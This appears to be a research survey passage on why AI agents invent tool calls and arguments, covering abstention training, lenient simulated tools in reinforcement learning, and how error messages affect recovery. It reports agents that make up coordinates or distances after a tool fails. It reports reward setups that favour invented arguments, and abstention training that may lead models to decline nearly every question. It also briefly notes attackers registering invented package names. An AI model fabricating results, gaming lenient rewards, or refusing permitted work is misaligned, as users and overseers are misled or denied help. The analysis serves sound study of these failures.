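| Model | Abstained on unanswerable word problems | Correct on MATH-500 | Correct on AMC 2023 |
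|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1%, 81% | 70%, 70% | 55%, 47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8%, 85% | 72%, 72% | 57%, 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0%, 4% | 70%, 70% | 57%, 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0%, 79% | 43%, 40% | 15%, 12% |

Three of the four models learned to abstain with little or no loss on MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems. They lost 3 to 8 percentage points on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, but that test has only 40 problems. The smallest model barely changed with 10% unanswerable problems and needed about 30% to learn to abstain reliably.

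The scoring rule helps to explain both the benefit and the cost. A correct answer to an answerable problem earns 1, and so does declining to answer an unanswerable one. Everything else earns 0. Suppose the model thinks that a problem has probability *q* of being unanswerable, and that it has probability *p* of solving the problem if it is answerable. Answering earns (1 − *q*)*p* on average and abstaining earns *q*, so abstaining is better when

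$$p<\frac{q}{1-q}$$

If training includes no unanswerable problems, the model never gains by abstaining. If 10% of problems are unanswerable and the model can't tell which, it should abstain whenever its chance of solving a problem is below about 11%, even on hard problems that do have an answer. At 50%, the threshold rises to 100%, so a model that can't tell the problems apart would do at least as well by always abstaining. In the experiments, training on a mix with 50% unanswerable problems reduced the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B on answerable problems from about 55% to 45%.

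Some of the training signal was also wrong. A language model, o3-mini, created the unanswerable problems by rewriting ordinary ones. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that only about 87% of the rewrites were correct. The rest could include problems that still had an answer, and training would reward the model for giving up on them.

Song and colleagues also report that the habit of declining unanswerable questions carried over from mathematics to factual questions. After the mixed training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 99% of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% after ordinary reinforcement learning. But the tests included no answerable factual questions. The model may have learned to recognize questions it couldn't answer, or it may have started declining almost every question that wasn't mathematics. A coding agent that declined so broadly would rarely invent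 a package but would also refuse to install real ones. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train both abstention and helpful clarification after a refusal.

*AWorld RL*, a collection of reinforcement-learning projects for agents, reports that Qwen3-4B-Instruct scored higher on the Berkeley leaderboard's multi-turn tasks after training on a fixed dataset. Its score rose from 21% to about 51% in the category where a needed function is missing, and from 26.5% to 62% on the ordinary tasks. Better tool use in general could explain much of the first increase, because the score depends on more than noticing the missing function. Even so, the increase is hard to reconcile with the claim that this kind of training inherently makes models less reliable when a tool is missing.

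## Whether lenient simulated tools teach agents to invent calls

During reinforcement learning, developers often use an emulated tool instead of the real service to answer an agent's calls. If the emulator accepts an argument that the real service would reject, nothing in training shows the agent that the argument was invented. This could plausibly teach agents to invent more calls, but it is still unknown whether it does. No published study seems to have trained the same agent on strict and lenient versions of the same tools while changing nothing else.

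### Why developers emulate tools

*GTM* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites speed, cost and upkeep as reasons to train agents on simulated tools. A web search service typically takes two or three seconds per query and may accept only 100 queries a minute. Reinforcement learning can need millions of calls, and one million would take about a week at that limit. Many services also charge for each call. Someone has to write and debug the connection to every service, then repair it whenever the interface changes.

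Real tools also have side effects. An agent makes many mistakes early in training, and a real email or payment tool would carry some of them out. *PhGPO* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds that emulation makes training runs reproducible, because network problems and changes to a live service can't affect the results.

*SynthTools* (Castellani, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compares tool emulators that run ordinary code with those that use a language model. Code always gives the same reply to the same call, but it limits how complex the tools can be. A language model can imitate almost any tool from a description, though less predictably. According to the paper, most synthetic training environments run their tools as code.

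Whether code or a language model simulates the tool affects how strict the simulation is. Ordinary Python functions reject undeclared arguments by default, but a language model rejects them only if it detects them and treats them as errors. Lenient replies are therefore most likely from language models and loosely written mocks.

### What three emulators do with an invalid call

Take the `create_calendar` tool again, and suppose an agent adds an undeclared `visibility` argument. The reply depends on the design of the emulator.

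SynthTools is a collection of 73,883 tools designed by a language model, and an emulator that runs them. When an agent makes a call, ordinary code checks the tool's name, the required parameters and the argument types. A language model then checks for less obvious problems, such as two arguments that contradict each other. If either check fails, the emulator returns an HTTP status code and a message about the first problem it found, as a web service would. Castellani and colleagues don't list undeclared arguments among the things the code checks, so one such as `visibility` might reach the language model, which could reject it or miss it.

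GTM is a single small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, that Ren and colleagues trained to imitate more than 20,000 tools. Its training data include four kinds of invalid call, each paired with a suitable error message:

- an argument of the wrong type
- a missing required parameter
- a parameter that does not exist
- a value that makes no sense

GTM should therefore reject `visibility`, and the reply should explain why.

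PhGPO is a method for training agents on tasks that need long sequences of tool calls. Its emulator prompts a large language model with the user's request, the tool's name and description, the arguments and the recent history, and asks for a short reply that resembles the tool's real output. Li and colleagues describe no step that checks the arguments against a schema. The language model might write an error message, but it could just as easily write that a private calendar was created. If the language model is unavailable, the emulator can pick a reply from a prepared pool or use a fixed template, so the reply depends little or not at all on whether the call was valid.

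| Emulator | What produces the reply | Usual reply to an invalid call | Treatment of an undeclared argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynthTools | Code, then a language model | Error message and status code | Not listed among the code's checks |
| GTM | A small model trained on example calls | Error message | Included in the training examples as an error |
| PhGPO | A large general-purpose model | A plausible response | No check described |

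PhGPO's emulator is the most lenient of the three, but it could not have taught PhGPO's agents to invent arguments. The model in training chooses only which tool to call. Its arguments are drawn from a list of recorded calls, using a separate set of scores. Training raises the scores of arguments that appeared in successful runs, which can make some recorded arguments more common but does not create new ones. The reward also discourages errors, since a call that runs earns 0.5 and one that fails or has badly formatted arguments loses 0.5. The same emulator could teach an agent to invent arguments if the agent wrote its own, because an invented argument would earn 0.5 whenever the emulator overlooked it.

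### How often the stricter emulators make mistakes

A strict design can still produce lenient replies. Castellani and colleagues tested SynthTools with eight to ten calls per tool and used a language model to judge the replies. Of the incorrect replies, 58.3% rejected a valid call, 31.5% had the right status but the wrong content, and only 10.0% accepted an invalid call. The paper reports the emulator's overall accuracy on this test as 86% in one place and 94% in another, so accepted invalid calls made up about 1.4% or 0.6% of all replies.

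Some wrong replies are harder to classify. In one of the paper's examples, an agent looks up a regulation that does not exist, and the reply contains the text "Error: Invalid regulation ID" along with the success status code 200. An agent that reads the text would see that the call had failed, but a training reward based only on the status code would count the call as correct.

Ren and colleagues had a much larger model judge GTM's replies to invalid calls. GTM recognized 95.3% of the calls as errors, compared with 82.1% for the model it was built from. The 95.3% combines all four kinds of error, so GTM's rate for nonexistent parameters alone could be higher or lower.

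Emulators also need to be scored on valid calls, because one that rejected everything would detect every error. InternLM2.5-1.8B, another small model in the comparison, recognized 91.0% of the invalid calls but gave fully acceptable replies to only 3.0% of simple valid ones. GTM gave fully acceptable replies to 95.5% of those valid calls, so it did not get its high detection score by rejecting everything.

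### Checking emulators against a live service

Language-model judges can tell whether a simulated reply looks right, but not whether the real service would have sent it. *MCP-Persona* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared emulated replies with real ones. It is a benchmark for agents that use personal applications such as Slack, Instagram and Lark, a workplace platform with chat and calendars. The benchmark emulates these tools because the real ones act on private accounts, which researchers can't easily share.

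To build the emulators, people wrote valid calls for each tool and ran them on the live servers with test accounts. A language model then changed these calls in ways that should make them fail, for example by leaving out a required field, using the wrong type or exceeding a numerical limit. Wang and colleagues ran the altered calls on the live servers too. A language model used each tool's schema and the recorded replies to write Python code that imitates the tool. For comparison, the researchers also tested emulators built from the documentation alone.

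The test used 50 real interactions with Lark's 14 tools, 25 successful and 25 failed. Before each one, the researchers gave the emulator the data the real account had contained, so it could not fail merely because a user or calendar was missing.

| Emulator based on | Accepted calls that succeeded on Lark | Accepted calls that failed on Lark | Agreed with Lark overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation alone | 12 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 58% |
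| Schema and recorded calls | 23 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 94% |

The documentation-only emulators accepted almost a third of the calls that Lark had rejected and rejected more than half of the calls that Lark had accepted. Wang and colleagues attribute the mistaken rejections to rules that the emulators made up. Their error messages were usually generic templates instead of Lark's own error codes and format. On METEOR, which measures how closely two texts match on a scale from 0 to 1, the documentation-only emulators' replies scored 0.32, while replies from the emulators based on recorded calls scored 0.87.

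With only 25 failed calls, the rate of wrong acceptances for the documentation-only emulators could plausibly be from about 17% to 52%. The paper's main text doesn't specify whether the 50 test interactions were separate from the recordings used to write the emulators. If they weren't, the 94% is probably too high for new calls.

The test also provides little evidence about invented arguments. The researchers did not set out to provoke failures from undeclared fields, and the results do not separate the 25 failed calls by type. An emulator could match Lark on all 25 and still accept `visibility`. That might even be correct, since some real services ignore unknown fields. But an agent trained on an accurate emulator of such a service could keep a habit of inventing fields, which causes errors at a stricter service.

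### How the reward could remove, preserve or strengthen a habit

A simple model shows what leniency could do during training. Suppose an agent makes only one choice, which is whether to add an invented argument to a call. It adds the argument with probability *p*. A single adjustable number θ controls this probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta}}$$

If valid calls earn an average reward of *R*<sub>valid</sub> and invalid ones earn *R*<sub>invalid</sub>, the expected reward is

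$$J=(1-p)\,R_{\text{valid}}+p\,R_{\text{invalid}}$$

Reinforcement learning changes θ in whichever direction increases *J*. Since *p* changes with θ at the rate *p*(1 − *p*), the gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=p(1-p)\,(R_{\text{invalid}}-R_{\text{valid}})$$

A positive gradient makes the invented argument more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In a made-up example, the agent starts with *p* = 0.2, so *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16, and it earns 0.6 on average for a valid call.

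| What the environment does with the invented argument | Average reward for the invalid call | Gradient | Effect on the habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects the call, and the task fails | 0 | −0.096 | Suppressed |
| Ignores the argument and runs the rest of the call | 0.6 | 0 | Left alone |
| Behaves as if the argument were real | 0.8 | +0.032 | Strengthened |

An invented argument can earn more reward than a valid call if the emulator accepts it. Suppose the task is to create a private calendar, and the real service requires a separate call to change who can see it. An agent that follows the real procedure sometimes gets the extra call wrong. If an agent instead adds an invented `visibility` argument to the first call, and the emulator reports that the calendar is private, the agent finishes in one step and succeeds more often.

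A simulated tool can ignore an invalid argument or respond as if it were valid, and the two affect training differently. If the tool ignores the argument, the gradient is zero and the agent should finish training with roughly the same 20% error rate it started with. Training has then failed to remove an error that came from somewhere else, such as pretraining. The reward teaches the agent to make the error more often only if the invalid call gets a higher reward than the valid one. In both cases, an agent trained with strict tools would end up with a lower error rate, so a gap between strict and lenient training would not show that leniency had made the error more common.

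Even a strict environment may only weakly discourage invalid calls, because agents can often repair a failed call and finish the task. If the agent recovers 90% of the time and the failed attempt carries no penalty, the invalid call receives an average reward of 0.54. The gradient is then −0.0096, a tenth of its value when the error ends the task. PhGPO's penalty for each failed call would discourage invalid calls more strongly.

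Rare habits are also slow to disappear. At *p* = 0.01, the gradient under full rejection is only about −0.006. With eight attempts at each task, there is only an 8% chance that any of them contains the invented argument. The agent may finish training before it has made the error often enough to unlearn it.

The training method can change the size of these effects. GRPO, the method used in *The Reasoning Trap*, subtracts the group's mean reward from each attempt's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose one of five attempts invents an argument, and the other four are valid and earn exactly 0.6 each. The attempt with the invented argument scores −2 if it earns 0 and +2 if it earns 0.8, so GRPO encourages it in the second case as strongly as it discourages it in the first. Real rewards are rarely this uniform. If 0.6 and 0.8 are success rates, and each attempt earns either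 0 or 1, chance will often hide the difference within a single group.

The same calculation roughly shows how much an inaccurate emulator matters. Suppose the agent receives an average reward of 0.6 when an emulator accepts its call and nothing when the emulator rejects it. Suppose also that the emulators accept invented arguments as often as they accepted the failed Lark calls, although the test does not establish this.

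| Emulator | Valid calls accepted | Invalid calls accepted | Gradient at *p* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy of a strict service | 100% | 0% | −0.096 |
| Based on schema and recorded calls | 92% | 4% | −0.084 |
| Based on documentation alone | 48% | 32% | −0.015 |

On these assumptions, all three emulators would reduce the habit of inventing calls, but the documentation-only one would provide only about a sixth of the pressure that a perfect copy would. Its wrong rejections weaken the pressure more than its wrong acceptances do. The gradient would be −0.065 if it accepted every valid call but still accepted 32% of invalid ones, and −0.046 if it rejected every invalid call but still accepted only 48% of valid ones. An emulator that is too strict with valid calls can also weaken the pressure against invented ones, because it makes valid calls less rewarding.

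The calculation shows which way the reward pushes a single choice. A real agent makes thousands of connected choices, and training on one affects many others, so the calculation can't show how much training would change a model's behavior or whether the habit of inventing calls would spread to other tools.

### What agents trained on emulated tools have shown

Ren and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison, because they trained some agents on GTM and others on real tools, then tested all of them on the real tools. With web search, both groups started with a score of 0.328. Training on GTM raised it to a peak of 0.418, and training on the real search service raised it to 0.424. Each step took 105 seconds with GTM and 661 seconds with the real service.

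The results were worse for a document-retrieval tool unlike anything in GTM's training data. With the real tool, the agent's accuracy rose from 0.21 to 0.40 over 100 steps. With GTM, it reached 0.34 by step 40 and then collapsed. A third agent, trained on GTM for 30 steps and on the real tool for the other 70, finished at 0.41. Ren and colleagues attribute the collapse to accumulated errors. The search experiment lasted only about 50 steps (calculated from the published times), so it may have ended too early to reveal a similar collapse.

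None of this shows that the agents learned to invent arguments. Ren and colleagues report task scores, which can fall for many reasons. A search or retrieval call may contain little more than a query, which leaves few chances to invent a parameter. GTM also generated the results itself, so it differed from the real tools in more than its response to invalid calls.

Both experiments were also lenient in another way. During training, GTM received the correct answer to each question and based its replies on that answer, so a badly worded query could bring back the right information when a real search would have returned nothing useful. An agent trained this way might never learn to write good queries, which would hurt its score on real tools even if every call it made was valid.

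Ren and colleagues also fine-tuned GTM to stand in for a compiler, which is closer to the work of a coding agent. It predicted whether CUDA kernels, small programs for graphics chips, would compile and how fast they would run. A call to a nonexistent function would normally stop such a program from compiling. GTM correctly predicted whether kernels would compile 90.65% of the time, but it sometimes accepted code that a real compiler would reject and sometimes rejected code that would compile.

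Before training, none of the agent's kernels were both correct and at least as fast as the standard version. After 40 training steps, 8% were with the real compiler and 5% with GTM's simulated one. The GTM run took 5,518 seconds, compared with 61,003 for the real compiler. Leniency in the simulated compiler could account for part of the difference between 8% and 5%, but so could wrong predictions about speed, or chance. Counting the calls to nonexistent functions in each agent's kernels would have been more informative.

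Castellani and colleagues trained three small Qwen3 base models on about 23,000 records of another model using SynthTools. All three improved on every test of tool use. On API-Bank, which uses working versions of common services, the largest model's score rose from 0.761 to 0.813. The models learned to copy the other model's calls through next-word prediction and received no reward for their own. These results show that training on records of emulated tool use can improve accuracy on other tools, but Castellani and colleagues did not compare SynthTools with a lenient version.

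Lenient tools can't be the only cause of such failures. *The Reasoning Trap* found that training on mathematics without tools also increased hallucinations about missing tools. Leniency could still make the problem worse, or it could affect invented arguments differently from calls to missing tools.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

To measure the effect of leniency, researchers would need to train copies of one base model that differ only in the feature under test. They could start by fine-tuning the model on examples of valid tool calls, so that it can use tools at all, and then make four copies:

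- Fine-tuning only: the copy gets no further training and serves as the baseline.
- Strict reinforcement learning: the emulated tools return an error for any undeclared argument.
- Lenient reinforcement learning: the same tools drop the undeclared argument and run the rest of the call.
- Non-tool reinforcement learning: the copy trains on mathematics problems without any tools.

The strict and lenient tools should be ordinary code and give identical replies to every valid call. If a language model wrote the replies, the two environments could differ in accuracy or style as well as in leniency. The design works best for invented arguments, because the lenient tool can ignore them and run the valid call that remains. When an agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, a lenient environment would have to make up the whole reply.

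The main result would be how often each copy's first attempt at a call is invalid on real services that none of the copies had used in training. Later attempts would also reflect how well the copy recovers from errors. The researchers would have to check each call against the service's specification as well as read the reply, because a service that ignores unknown fields would accept an invented argument without reporting an error. They would also need to report how often each copy made no call, since a model can reduce its number of invalid calls by making fewer calls.

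The table shows three results that such an experiment could produce. All the numbers are invented.

| Possible finding | Fine-tuning only | Strict tools | Lenient tools | No tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient tools leave the habit alone | 8% | 3% | 8% | 8% |
| Lenient tools strengthen the habit | 8% | 3% | 13% | 8% |
| Reinforcement learning strengthens the habit, and strict tools cancel the increase | 8% | 8% | 13% | 13% |

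The gap between strict and lenient tools is five percentage points in both the top and bottom rows, so readers need the fine-tuned baseline to tell the two cases apart. In the top row, strict training removed errors and lenient training did not. In the bottom row, the lenient copy is worse than it was before reinforcement learning.

The baseline isn't enough to identify the cause of an increase, though. With lenient tools, the rate rises from 8% to 13% in both the middle and bottom rows, so the copy trained on mathematics is needed to tell them apart. If that copy's rate stays at 8%, the lenient tools are the likely cause, but if it also rises to 13%, reinforcement learning can produce the increase without them.

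The copies would also need to have learned similar amounts, unlike the two tool-trained models in *The Reasoning Trap*. Saving checkpoints throughout training would let researchers compare strict and lenient agents at the same level of success on valid tasks. Training reward wouldn't be a fair measure of that success, because the lenient environment also rewards invalid calls.

Distinguishing 8% from 13% reliably would take roughly 600 independent test tasks per copy. The researchers would also have to repeat each kind of training several times to measure how much the result depends on chance during training, which extra test tasks would not show. Repeating the training is expensive with large models, but the models in the GTM and SynthTools experiments had seven billion parameters or fewer.

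Another version could vary how often the environment forgives an invalid call. In the simple model, forgiving half of them by ignoring the argument would change the gradient from −0.096 to −0.048, so the habit would still shrink, but more slowly. If real agents' error rates rose steadily as the environment forgave more calls, that would be stronger evidence than a single comparison between strict and lenient tools. Another copy could train with an emulator that acts on invented arguments instead of ignoring them, since the reward favors invention in that case.

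## What real error messages change

An error message can affect an agent in two ways. At run time, it enters the conversation, and the agent may use it to correct the failed call. The model's weights stay the same, so the agent may make the same mistake in its next conversation. During training, errors can change how likely the model is to write an invalid call in the first place. There is much less evidence for this second effect, partly because few studies report the first-attempt invalid-call rate, the share of calls that are invalid before the agent has seen any error.

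### How a failed call gets repaired

Suppose an agent calls `create_calendar` with a `title` field, but the real field is `summary`. After reading the service's reply, the model can correct the call, repeat it unchanged, try another tool, or stop and tell the user. How much help it gets depends on the reply:

| Reply | What the agent can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Success, with `title` silently ignored | Nothing |
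| HTTP 400 | The call failed |
| "Unknown field: title" | Which part of the call is wrong |
| "Unknown field: title. Allowed fields: summary, timeZone" | Which part is wrong and what could replace it |

Agents repair many of their errors without help from a person. *LH-Bench* (2026) includes 96 runs in which coding agents turned visual designs into code. The agents made 590 errors and corrected 70.3% of them. They recovered from more than 85% of errors that produced structured, compiler-style feedback, such as syntax and type errors, but from only 17% of those that produced ambiguous signals about configuration. The study didn't give different messages for the same error, so syntax errors may be easier to fix whatever the message.

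Agents that recover from an error usually do so quickly. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports a median recovery time of two steps for each model tested. Some errors took much longer, especially in web tasks, and agents did not always fix an error soon after recognizing it.

### The same failure with different messages

In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) measured the effect of wording by giving agents different messages about the same failure. They replayed tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard up to a chosen call, replaced that call with a failing one, and let the agent continue. They used 168 scenarios, five recent OpenAI models and six messages, with three runs of each combination. They counted an agent as recovered if every service ended the turn in the correct state.

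The table shows the average recovery rate for four of the messages. The least informative was "Operation failed." The others stated the cause, either alone or followed by a correct or incorrect next step.

| What went wrong | "Operation failed." | Cause | Cause and correct step | Cause and incorrect step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit or format | 83% | 79% | 82% | 81% |
| Missing required field | 86% | 88% | 88% | 87% |
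| Wrong tool | 80% | 81% | 81% | 81% |
| Nonexistent identifier | 98% | 98% | 97% | 99% |
| Expired login | 61% | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| Missing permission | 0% | 0% | 53% | 0% |
| Rate limit | 59% | 5% | 88% | 66% |

When the call itself was wrong, as in the first four rows, the wording of the error message changed recovery by at most four percentage points. The agents could see the faulty call and the tools' schemas, so they could usually work out the correction from a bare notice of failure. Wording mattered far more when the problem was outside the call. After a rate limit, a message that gave the cause led most agents to give up, while one that named the call to repeat raised recovery to 88%.

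Bad advice could be worse than none. For expired logins, another message recommended a terminal command that the agents could not run. Average recovery fell to 45%. GPT-6 Astra's recovery fell to 6%, from 75% when the message gave only the cause, although it had a login tool that would have solved the problem.

None of the seven failures was a call to a nonexistent tool. The wrong-tool calls could contain arguments that the called tool does not declare, but these were real arguments meant for another tool. Xu and Wu also inserted the faulty calls themselves, so the experiment does not measure how often models make these mistakes on the first attempt. Correcting an inserted mistake may be easier than correcting one the model was inclined to make. For example, a model that strongly associates calendars with a `visibility` field might try it again under a slightly different name.

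Messages that list the valid options may help more when an agent can't already see them. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which external programs checked an agent's proposed actions. For one model, feedback naming the permitted alternatives raised the number of repaired tasks from 14 to 36 out of 50. The paper also cites a study of agents writing database queries, where the database's raw errors worked about as well as feedback based on its schema. In that study, the main benefit came from detecting the failure and trying again.

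A package registry can't easily list the valid options, since one like PyPI has hundreds of thousands of names. "No matching distribution found" rules out one guess but does not identify the right package. An agent that wrote the name from memory has no schema to consult either, so the small effect that wording had in the first four rows may not carry over to packages.

### Where the error appears in the conversation

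Woo and colleagues varied how errors reached 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. An error could stay in the tool's reply, where agents normally find it, or appear in a new message in the user's turn. The researchers also tested removing the failed call from the conversation. Some versions included a sentence of guidance, such as a note that the call needed a corrected value.

Removing the failed call made Llama models much worse at deciding when to stop. Keeping the call and adding the guidance in a new user message avoided this problem, though no arrangement was best for every model. On ToolMaze, a benchmark with deliberately broken tools, an automatic version of this method raised the success rate after explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and 10.5 points for models with 32 to 70 billion. The automatic version made no measurable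 difference on a set of 24 tasks that included silently corrupted results.

A record of the failed call can also lead a model to copy it. In another study that Woo and colleagues cite, such a record raised very small models' probability of repeating the call from 6% to 54%. A description of the failure removed about three quarters of that increase. Deleting the failed attempt and starting again led to the most repeats, probably because the model had no sign that anything had gone wrong. The same could happen with packages, since models often give the same invented name every time they receive the same prompt.

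The automatic method might not help with a missing package, because it adds guidance only when the right response is clear. It treats a non-zero exit code, the usual sign that a command has failed, as ambiguous, and a failed `pip install` returns one. Even a person reading the error would need to know why the agent wanted the package before suggesting another.

### Rehearsing calls in Gecko

An agent can also receive errors before it contacts the real service. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Gecko*, built a simulator in which an agent rehearses a task:

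1. The agent proposes a tool call.
2. Ordinary code checks that the tool exists, that the required arguments are present, that there are no undeclared arguments, and that the types are correct.
3. A language model checks for values that don't fit the tool's description, such as "Apple Inc." where the tool expects a stock symbol.
4. If the call passes, a language model writes a plausible reply and updates a summary of the task's progress.
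5. At the end, another prompt asks a model whether the task is complete. If it isn't, the agent gets feedback and starts again.

After a successful rehearsal, the system adds the plan to the user's original request and lets the agent use the real tools. If every rehearsal fails, the agent works without a plan.

In tests, the first check caught every formal error. The language-model check caught 63% to 71% of unsuitable values, depending on the model. On simple one-call tasks, GPT-4o answered 92.25% correctly without a retry and 96.50% when the system allowed up to three. Most of the improvement came from the first retry. Allowing up to three retries increased the average time per task from 7.5 to 18.1 seconds and the cost from about 1.0 to 2.6 cents.

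These scores count every kind of wrong call, including calls to a real tool with a wrong value. GPT-4o completed 61.0% of longer tasks without Gecko and 72.0% with it. Removing the argument checks lowered the 72.0% only to 70.5%, while removing the judgment of whether the task was complete lowered it to 61.5%. Invented tools and arguments may therefore have caused few of GPT-4o's failures, which makes sense because it had the schemas in its prompt. Alternatively, the later steps may have caught some of the same mistakes.

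Gecko also made GPT-4o less likely to call a tool when none of those available could do the job. GPT-4o correctly made no call in 95.8% of such tasks written by experts, up from 84.2%, and in 93.4% of those from real users, up from 78.5%.

A schema check offers less protection when a coding agent has a terminal. If the agent's `run_command` tool accepts any text, `pip install made-up-name` passes the check, and the simulator could report a successful installation. Catching the invented package would require checking the package registry.

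### Training with basic error codes

Lv, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of training agents in their test environment, OpenAgent. They started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and a sandbox of 12 tools for looking up places in Beijing, with random strings in place of the real names. They trained one copy of the model by supervised fine-tuning on successful examples. They trained another by reinforcement learning with GRPO, and it received only basic error codes when a call failed. Its reward was based 80% on the answer and 20% on the format.

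With the original tools, the fine-tuned agent answered 82% of the 880 test tasks correctly and the reinforcement-learning agent 91%. The researchers then made one of three tools fail in various ways. The table gives accuracy at the end of training, averaged over the three tools.

| Reply from the failing tool | Fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55% | 63% |
| An error stating that the tool is unavailable | 55% | 68% |
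| An error naming a replacement tool | 57% | 89% |
| An error giving a new required value | 58% | 84% |

The fine-tuned agent did little better with an error message than with an empty reply. It probably scored above 50% because many tasks did not need the failing tool. The reinforcement-learning agent used explicit instructions well, even though it had seen only basic codes in training. Its score was 21 points higher when the error named a replacement than when it stated only that the tool was unavailable.

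Before any training with errors, the model already responded well when an error named a replacement. It averaged 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1 for how readily an agent changes course. Reinforcement learning mostly preserved this ability, with a score of 0.99, while fine-tuning damaged it, reducing the score to 0.21. But reinforcement learning made the agent less adaptable after plain errors, which contain no instructions, lowering its score from 0.57 to 0.37.

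The comparison also changed both the training method and the exposure to errors, because only the reinforcement-learning agent encountered errors during training. Isolating the effect of the errors would have required a reinforcement-learning agent trained without error codes, or another trained with full messages.

### Old tool names and impossible tasks

Lv and colleagues also renamed tools and measured the tool error rate, the share of all calls that were invalid. These tests are closer to the problem of invented names, because an agent that relies on memory will use a name that no longer exists. In one example, the tool list contained `search_for_map_coordinates`, but the fine-tuned agent called the old `search_map_coordinates`. After receiving an error, it made up the coordinates and passed them to another tool.

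The first three rows of this table are averages over the three renamed tools:

| Change | Tool error rate, fine-tuning | Tool error rate, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| A synonym for the tool's name | 3.6% | 3.5% |
| An extra word or character in the name | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| A random identifier as the name | 7.3% | 5.4% |
| Medical tools instead of map tools | 16.1% | 7.5% |

The averages hide differences between tools. When the researchers replaced the name of the adult ticket-price tool with a synonym, the reinforcement-learning agent had the higher error rate, 10.6% compared with 4.8%. The rates also include calls made after earlier errors, so they don't measure first attempts.

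In another test, a necessary tool failed and no replacement existed. The original model correctly declined to answer in 12.2% of cases, and the fine-tuned agent in only 0.2%. The reinforcement-learning agent also refused too rarely. It often acknowledged that the tool was unavailable and then made up an answer, in one case by assuming that two places were about 10,000 meters apart. Every training task had been solvable, so refusing had never earned the points for a correct answer. Song and colleagues similarly found that models declined to answer less often after training on solvable mathematics problems.

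### Training on examples of recovery

Instead of waiting for an agent to make errors, developers can put failures into its training examples. Lv and colleagues did this with a method they call Perturbation-Augmented Fine-Tuning. They altered 30% of the examples in three ways:

- After an ordinary call, they inserted an unexpected reply, such as a notice that a value was out of date, followed by the right correction.
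- They inserted an error that made the task impossible, followed by a refusal.
- They changed the names and descriptions of tools.

The refusal rate rose from 0.2% to 99.6%. The agent still solved most of the solvable tasks, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. When an error named a replacement tool, the reported loss of accuracy shrank from 45.3% to 5.3%. The paper's detailed results imply a smaller original loss, between 21% and 41% depending on the tool, but the improvement is still large.

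Training on one kind of alteration did little to teach the agent to handle the other. When trained only on recoverable failures, the agent followed redirections well but refused just 1.7% of the impossible tasks. When trained only on impossible tasks, it refused 99.2% of them but still handled redirections badly.

One test gives a rough idea of the effect on first attempts. In it, a familiar tool kept its name, but its new description ruled out the old use, and another tool did the original job. The old tool returned a plausible result instead of an error, so an agent usually had to choose the right tool from the start. An agent trained with ordinary fine-tuning lost 50.4% of its accuracy. Adding examples of recovery to the training reduced the loss to 30.1%, while adding changed names and descriptions reduced it to 14.9%. Examples of errors seem to have helped the agent choose better, but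 practice with unfamiliar names helped more. The researchers did not report the tool error rate after this training, so it is unclear how many invalid calls it prevented.

Lv and colleagues tested whether the differences between the two original training methods depended on the sandbox. They replaced its distance tool with a live driving-distance service from Amap, a Chinese mapping company, retrained both agents, and found the same general patterns. The test covered one tool and did not compare training on Amap's full error messages with training on bare codes.

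Other work has trained models on failed calls. Zhang and colleagues describe TRICE, which combines imitation of good examples with reinforcement learning guided by the results of real tools. Xu and Wu cite a study in which models often repeated failed calls, and training them to diagnose the failure improved their recovery. These results concern how well a model repairs a call, which can improve even if its first call is invalid just as often.

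### Errors that never arrive

An agent can't learn from an error that the service doesn't return. Once somebody registers an invented package's name, installing it no longer fails, and training could make an agent less likely to notice the mistake. If every unregistered name fails in the sandbox and every package that installs is the right one, the agent may learn that a successful installation confirms its guess, which an attacker can exploit by registering an invented name.

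Some services ignore unknown fields and return no error. If an agent invents a `visibility` field to make a calendar private, training on the live service would not discourage this unless the reward also depended on whether the calendar was private. To teach the agent not to invent fields, developers would have to check its calls against the specification and return an error that the real service would not.

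### Better results with the same first mistakes

An agent can finish more tasks without making fewer invalid first calls. Suppose *e* is the probability that its first call is invalid, and *r* is the probability that it recovers from an invalid call. If a valid first call always leads to success, the final success rate is

$$S=(1-e)+er=1-e(1-r)$$

The following made-up agents show how different habits can produce nearly the same score:

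| Agent | First call invalid | Recovers from an invalid call | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Learns to write valid calls | 4% | 50% | 98% |
| Learns to repair calls | 20% | 90% | 98% |
| Guesses more often but repairs better | 30% | 95% | 98.5% |

A reward based only on final success would favor the last agent, which makes the most mistakes. As in the earlier gradient example, this reward gives an agent less incentive to avoid first mistakes as it gets better at recovering from them. Reducing the first-mistake rate *e* by one percentage point raises final success by 1 − *r* points, and increasing the recovery rate *r* by one point raises it by *e* points. Before training, reducing *e* by a point adds 0.5 points and increasing *r* by a point adds 0.2. When *r* reaches 90% and *e* is still 20%, reducing *e* adds only 0.1 points while increasing *r*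 still adds 0.2, so the agent gains more from getting better at repairs.

Penalizing each invalid call would make reducing *e* more valuable. If the penalty for an invalid first call were half the penalty for a failed task, reducing *e* by one point would be worth 0.6 points even with 90% recovery. Too large a penalty could make the agent avoid tools altogether.

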